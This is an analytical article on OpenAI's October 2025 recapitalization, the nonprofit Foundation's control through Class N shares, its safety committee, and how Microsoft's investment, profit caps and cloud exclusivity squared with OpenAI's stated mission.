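The companies also had to agree how many shares Microsoft would get for its capped claim on profits. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. A lower valuation would presumably have given Microsoft a larger percentage. They settled on the 32.5% in the September memorandum. New shares issued to investors then diluted Microsoft's stake to roughly 27%. If Microsoft bought none of the new shares, those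 shares made up about a sixth of the total.

When the deal closed on 28 October, the Foundation held 26%, worth about $130 billion, and current and former employees and other investors held 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

The Foundation owns 26% of the PBC, which would be too little to choose the board alone in an ordinary company, but it holds a special class of shares called Class N. Under an agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation has the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors as long as it keeps those shares, and can also remove directors. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or a material part of its assets, or, with an exception for some acquisitions, create other shares that carry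 a vote on directors. Microsoft's 27% stake does not let it appoint any directors. OpenAI did not say in either of its October posts whether Microsoft had kept any approval rights.

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, did much to secure these powers. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI dropped that part of the plan after the two offices intervened. Taylor wrote that talks with the offices had led to "several changes" and that the nonprofit "remains" in control, but he did not explain that OpenAI had once proposed otherwise.

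Both states focused on safety. On safety and security questions, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the PBC's board meetings but may not be a PBC director. California also required a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety.

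The Delaware Department of Justice also required the PBC to follow the principles in the Charter, which include the pledge to assist another project. The new terms require the Foundation's approval for a merger or sale, so the nonprofit can itself block the kind of transaction that Microsoft could block under the 2019 agreement.

The states kept less power for themselves. California must receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a reduction in its Class N rights, but the agreement does not give the attorney general a veto over such changes. The Foundation's board can also give up the Foundation's Class N shares, which would end its control.

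### Is the Foundation's control real?

GeekWire described the Foundation after the recapitalization as "a minority shareholder in the company it had once controlled". The Foundation did hold a minority stake, but "had once controlled" overlooks the Class N shares. Taylor testified at trial that the nonprofit's board still controlled the PBC despite its 26% stake. Fortune (2025) reported other critics' concern that profits meant for charity would go to investors, founders and employees. That could happen even if the Foundation kept every vote.

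Robert Weissman of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen doubted that the legal powers meant much. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that he called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. The dismissal of Altman is a counterexample, since the board acted against the wishes of OpenAI's executives, staff and largest investor. But Altman was reinstated and the directors who led the dismissal lost their seats, so it gives little assurance that the board would prevail in another dispute.

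Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff told reporters during the trial that Microsoft had vetted the nonprofit's directors and that the same people ran the for-profit. He asked whether the nonprofit was controlling the business "or is it vice versa?" He exaggerated Microsoft's part, because the text messages concern the small board formed in November 2023, and most of the present directors joined later. He also said the PBC's directors had a duty to maximize profits, but they are not allowed to consider profits when deciding on safety.

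OpenAI lists 11 Foundation directors and says that all of them except Kolter also serve on the PBC's board, to avoid "fragmented governance". So when the Foundation reviews a decision by the PBC's board, the reviewers are mostly the people who made it. The California Attorney General required directors who sit on both boards to take annual training in the duties they owe to each.

Delaware gave OpenAI until 28 October 2026 to have a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. In November 2026, OpenAI's page still described this as a future change, though OpenAI may not have updated the page. Even after the change, nine of the 11 directors would sit on both boards. The best evidence of independent control would be the safety committee stopping a release that the company wanted. Neither state's published conditions require OpenAI to disclose such a decision.

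## Did relying on Microsoft fit the mission that the announcements stated?

Microsoft paid for computing that OpenAI could hardly have bought with donations, and in that respect the partnership served the mission. But OpenAI still went into the product business, though it had said in 2019 that the partnership would keep it out. OpenAI also presented its capped-profit form as a way to raise money while sharing AI's benefits broadly. It set the caps so high that the nonprofit would have received no profits until investors and employees had taken more than $250 billion.

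### How the argument changed

In July 2019 OpenAI argued that it should pay for computing by licensing technology through Microsoft, because building a product would change its focus. It hoped AGI would give everyone the "economic freedom" to do what they found most fulfilling, and it considered sharing AGI's economic gains widely to be part of its mission.

By January 2023 OpenAI no longer treated products as a distraction. It wrote that learning from real-world use was critical to making AI safe, and that "scaling that use" also spread the benefits. Both claims are plausible, since users find failures that a lab's own testers miss, and wider access lets more people benefit. But by this reasoning almost any growth in sales is progress on the mission, so it can't be used to tell when selling has begun to crowd out other work.

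OpenAI's idea of sharing benefits had also changed. In 2019 it meant a share of the wealth that AGI would create, but by 2023 it meant that more people and companies would use OpenAI's systems. The later posts kept the second meaning. OpenAI and Microsoft promised "the best AI tools for everyone" in September 2025, and OpenAI wrote of making AI's benefits "broadly accessible" that October and of "delivering the benefits of AI broadly" in April 2026. Access is a smaller promise than a share of the wealth, because a customer can use a product without getting any of the profit from it.

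The word "mission" does not appear in the October 2025 or April 2026 posts, which are mostly about products, growth and flexibility. That alone is weak evidence that OpenAI had become less committed to its mission, because both posts summarize contract terms, and in October OpenAI's chair covered the nonprofit's role separately.

### Licensing instead of products

OpenAI's leaders had considered selling products well before they said that doing so would change their focus. In March 2018, Altman told Microsoft about a planned commercial venture to sell AI training hardware and related services, according to the January 2026 ruling that sent *Musk v. Altman* to trial, which FindLaw published as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

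Licensing also worked against the mission by limiting what OpenAI could open-source, which the 2019 announcement did not mention. According to the ruling, Microsoft received an exclusive licence to commercialize one of OpenAI's models for a year, and OpenAI could not make that model open source during the year. When the founders set up the nonprofit in 2015, they had agreed that it would seek to open-source its technology for the public's benefit. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it was "now able" to release certain open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This suggests that its agreement with Microsoft had restricted at least some such releases until then.

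OpenAI's plan to avoid building products lasted about three and a half years at most. By September 2020 outside developers could use GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, which was still close to licensing because other companies made the applications. But ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was OpenAI's own consumer product, and OpenAI began charging $20 a month for a premium version on 1 February 2023.

Documents that GeekWire reviewed show how Microsoft's money contributed to the change. In February 2021, while negotiating the second investment, Altman wrote to Microsoft's team that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". Two years earlier, he had sent Musk a draft announcement of the capped-profit company saying that investors should never expect a profit. The email's enthusiasm proves little, since people flatter investors during negotiations, but Altman also offered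 to "move significantly from the term sheet", which is better evidence of how much OpenAI wanted the deal.

Murati, then vice president of applied AI and partnerships, wrote in her notes that the goal people at OpenAI cited most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that, according to Nadella and Scott, OpenAI had to reach it to justify Microsoft's next investment, which could be as much as $10 billion. Murati testified that Altman told her the same thing. OpenAI then expanded its sales and marketing team and its business for corporate customers.

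Murati's notes record Altman's account of what Microsoft's executives had said, so they are weak evidence of Microsoft's exact demand but much stronger evidence of what OpenAI's staff believed they were working toward. The target was only 1% of the possible investment, so Microsoft can't have needed the income and presumably wanted proof that OpenAI could sell something. Still, the target reversed the reasoning of 2019, when Microsoft's investment was supposed to let OpenAI avoid building a product to cover its costs. OpenAI's staff now thought they needed sales to get the investment.

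Nadella's messages about ChatGPT are less damaging than they may look. In mid-January 2023 he asked Altman when OpenAI would start charging for subscriptions. Altman hoped to be ready by the end of the month because "we are just so out of capacity". He asked if Nadella had a preference, and Nadella said sooner was best. Two weeks later Nadella asked how many subscribers had signed up. Altman replied that OpenAI had reached its limit of 6 million daily users and had turned away 50 million people.

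OpenAI would therefore probably have introduced a subscription without pressure from Microsoft. That 50 million people were shut out also supports OpenAI's case for the partnership, because OpenAI could have served them only with more computers. But Altman did ask his largest investor when to start charging. OpenAI's January 2023 announcement, published at about the time of these messages, did not mention ChatGPT.

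### What the profit caps allowed

OpenAI also wrote in that announcement that its capped-profit structure let it raise capital "without sacrificing our core beliefs". Eleven months earlier, Altman had sent Microsoft plans to change that structure. According to FindLaw, one objective was to remove the nonprofit from formal control "to mitigate private benefit risk", presumably the legal risk that a charity runs when it serves private interests. OpenAI did not carry out that plan at the time, but Altman already found the structure awkward when OpenAI praised it in public.

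The same ruling gives the cap on each of Microsoft's first three investments:

| Investment | Amount | Most that Microsoft could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | 6 at first |
| Total | $13 billion | $92 billion at first | About 7 |

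The multiple fell after 2019, which is consistent with the caps being rewards for risk, since OpenAI was a safer investment by 2021. Unlike the earlier caps, the third one grew over time. If the first increase took effect in January 2025, the $60 billion would have become $72 billion that year and about $179 billion by January 2030. OpenAI's January 2023 statement that it "remains a capped-profit company" was true, but the longer it took to become profitable, the more Microsoft could collect before profits went to the nonprofit.

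Eight days before the July 2019 announcement, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote to Nadella, Scott and other executives that the cap on Microsoft's return was larger than 90% of public companies, presumably by market value. She was not sure that it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic", GeekWire reported. She also expected that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from selling it Azure services, which the caps did not limit, than from the capped return on its investment.

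In a deposition, OpenAI's representative put the cap for the whole company "north of $250 billion". Even if all of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of a little over $20 billion had been profit, OpenAI would have needed more than 12 years at that rate to reach the cap.

Hood was right about ordinary success, since a company can do very well without earning its investors 20 times their money. But OpenAI designed the caps for a case in which AGI produced more wealth than any company had before. If OpenAI had made $1 trillion in profit, the nonprofit could have received nearly $750 billion of it. So the caps protected the public's share only if OpenAI succeeded on the scale its founders hoped for.

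### What replaced the caps

In the recapitalization of October 2025, investors exchanged their capped interests for ordinary shares, which have no limit on returns. Microsoft had invested about $13.75 billion by then, including $750 million in late 2024, and its stake of roughly 27% was worth about $135 billion. That is nearly ten times its investment and more than the $104 billion that its first three caps would have allowed in 2025. The comparison is rough because the value of shares can fall, while the caps applied to profits paid out.

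The nonprofit gained something too. Before, it was last in line for the profits. Now it owns 26% of the company and has a claim on the first dollar. Suppose that the old cap was exactly $250 billion and that OpenAI eventually pays out all its profits to its owners. The nonprofit would receive:

| Total profits | Under the caps | With 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | Nothing | $52 billion |
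| $340 billion | $90 billion | $88 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $260 billion |

These figures leave out the growth of Microsoft's third cap and any caps for later investors, which would have made the old terms worse for the nonprofit. They also leave out new share issues, which could shrink the nonprofit's 26% stake, and its warrant, which could increase it. On these assumptions, the nonprofit is better off with shares if OpenAI becomes a merely successful company, but it gave up the most if AGI creates enormous wealth, which is the case its mission was about.

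### Who depended on whom

Microsoft was OpenAI's only supplier of computing for the first several years of their partnership. In 2020 Microsoft announced a supercomputer built only for OpenAI and ranked it among the five most powerful publicly disclosed. Microsoft depended much less on OpenAI. In a November 2023 interview Nadella said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation", and that Microsoft had the people, computers and data to do it.

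That interview is among the evidence in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator. FTC staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with the rival lab Anthropic, using internal documents that the FTC ordered the five companies to hand over.

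FTC staff described a pattern of "circular spending", in which an AI developer has to spend much of a cloud company's investment on that company's own services. They wrote that exclusive contracts and technical barriers could make it harder for a developer to switch clouds or use several at once. Lina Khan, the FTC's chair at the time, said in the agency's press release that such partnerships can "create lock-in".

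The study is useful because the staff saw contracts that the public had not. They made no finding that any company had broken the law, and they withheld many details, often including which company a document came from. For example, one partnership effectively stopped the developer from releasing a new model before it was available on its partner's cloud, but the staff did not say which one. The study therefore supports the general claim that these deals made AI developers dependent, but it is weaker evidence of how much OpenAI depended on Microsoft.

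OpenAI has since spread its purchases across several suppliers. Six days after it committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, it signed its $38 billion contract with Amazon. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI had relied on a single provider three years earlier and that using several gave it "resilience". But the new Azure commitment was more than six times the size of the Amazon contract and more than 12 times OpenAI's revenue for 2025. OpenAI also owes Microsoft a share of its revenue, reportedly about 20%. It now depends less on one supplier's goodwill, but it has to sell far more to pay what it owes.

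Meanwhile Microsoft has come to depend on OpenAI as a customer. In the year to June 2026 it recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, including revenue share payments, according to a Microsoft filing quoted by the newsletter Where's Your Ed At. That was more than 7% of its total revenue. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming* reported that Microsoft had not given the figure before. Bloomberg estimated that OpenAI accounted for about 70% of Microsoft's AI sales, assuming those sales had kept growing at the rate Microsoft reported in March.

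Hood's 2019 prediction looks sound. In one year Microsoft took in more revenue from OpenAI than it had invested in the company by the end of 2024, although it also had to pay for the data centres that served OpenAI.

Exclusivity worked against the mission as OpenAI described it in 2023. If wide use spreads the benefits of AI, a contract that kept OpenAI's API on one cloud limited their spread. Windows Central reported on a leaked OpenAI memo from April 2026 that described customer demand as "frankly staggering" since a $50 billion agreement with Amazon that February. That may be an exaggeration, but OpenAI did drop the restriction in April.

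### Could OpenAI have managed without Microsoft?

Nadella testified at the trial that Microsoft had taken a risk that no one else would, and had advanced OpenAI's mission by doing so. Evidence from before the 2019 investment mostly supports his claim about the risk. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no "immediate breakthrough in AGI". Bill Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI instead. The other limited partners together invested less than $200 million, compared with Microsoft's $1 billion.

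Donations would not have been enough either. Musk, one of the largest donors, gave $38 million in total. The FTC quotes an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive that by 2024 a single leading model cost close to $1 billion to train. OpenAI could have stayed a charity and done smaller experiments, but it could not have built the systems it thought its mission required.

Microsoft's risk was smaller than the sums suggest, however, because part of the money came back to it as payment for Azure. An unnamed cloud company in the FTC's study noted that it could resell the computing capacity or use it internally if its AI partner ran out of money. Microsoft also had a strong commercial motive. In June 2019 Scott told Nadella and Gates that he had become "very, very worried" about how far ahead Google was in training AI models. OpenAI did not mention this motive when it said in 2023 that Microsoft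 "shares this vision and our values", but the two companies' aims did overlap, since OpenAI's founders had also wanted "someone other than Google" to develop AGI.

OpenAI's need for billions of dollars does not explain every term it accepted. It might have obtained the money with lower caps or a shorter period of exclusivity, but there is no way to know. In 2020 Musk said that Microsoft had "captured" OpenAI. That was a fair description of OpenAI's finances, since Microsoft then supplied both its computing and most of its outside capital. It fits the later history less well, because by April 2026 OpenAI had negotiated its way out of exclusivity. Doing so took more than five years, however, and in the meantime OpenAI had made the $250 billion commitment to Azure.

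Scott had raised a different objection in March 2018, when he heard about Altman's plan for a commercial venture. He wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about the plan, and he could not imagine that they had funded an open research effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

The ruling on FindLaw partly answers his question, at least for Musk. In November 2017, after Brockman and Altman had assured Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit, Brockman wrote privately that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a social purpose. But Altman sent Musk the proposed terms of the for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft of its announcement in March 2019, and Musk replied to neither. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk either the size of the profit cap or that the nonprofit had moved substantially all of its assets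 to the new company. Musk therefore had notice that investors' returns would be capped, but apparently not of how much they could take before the charity received anything.
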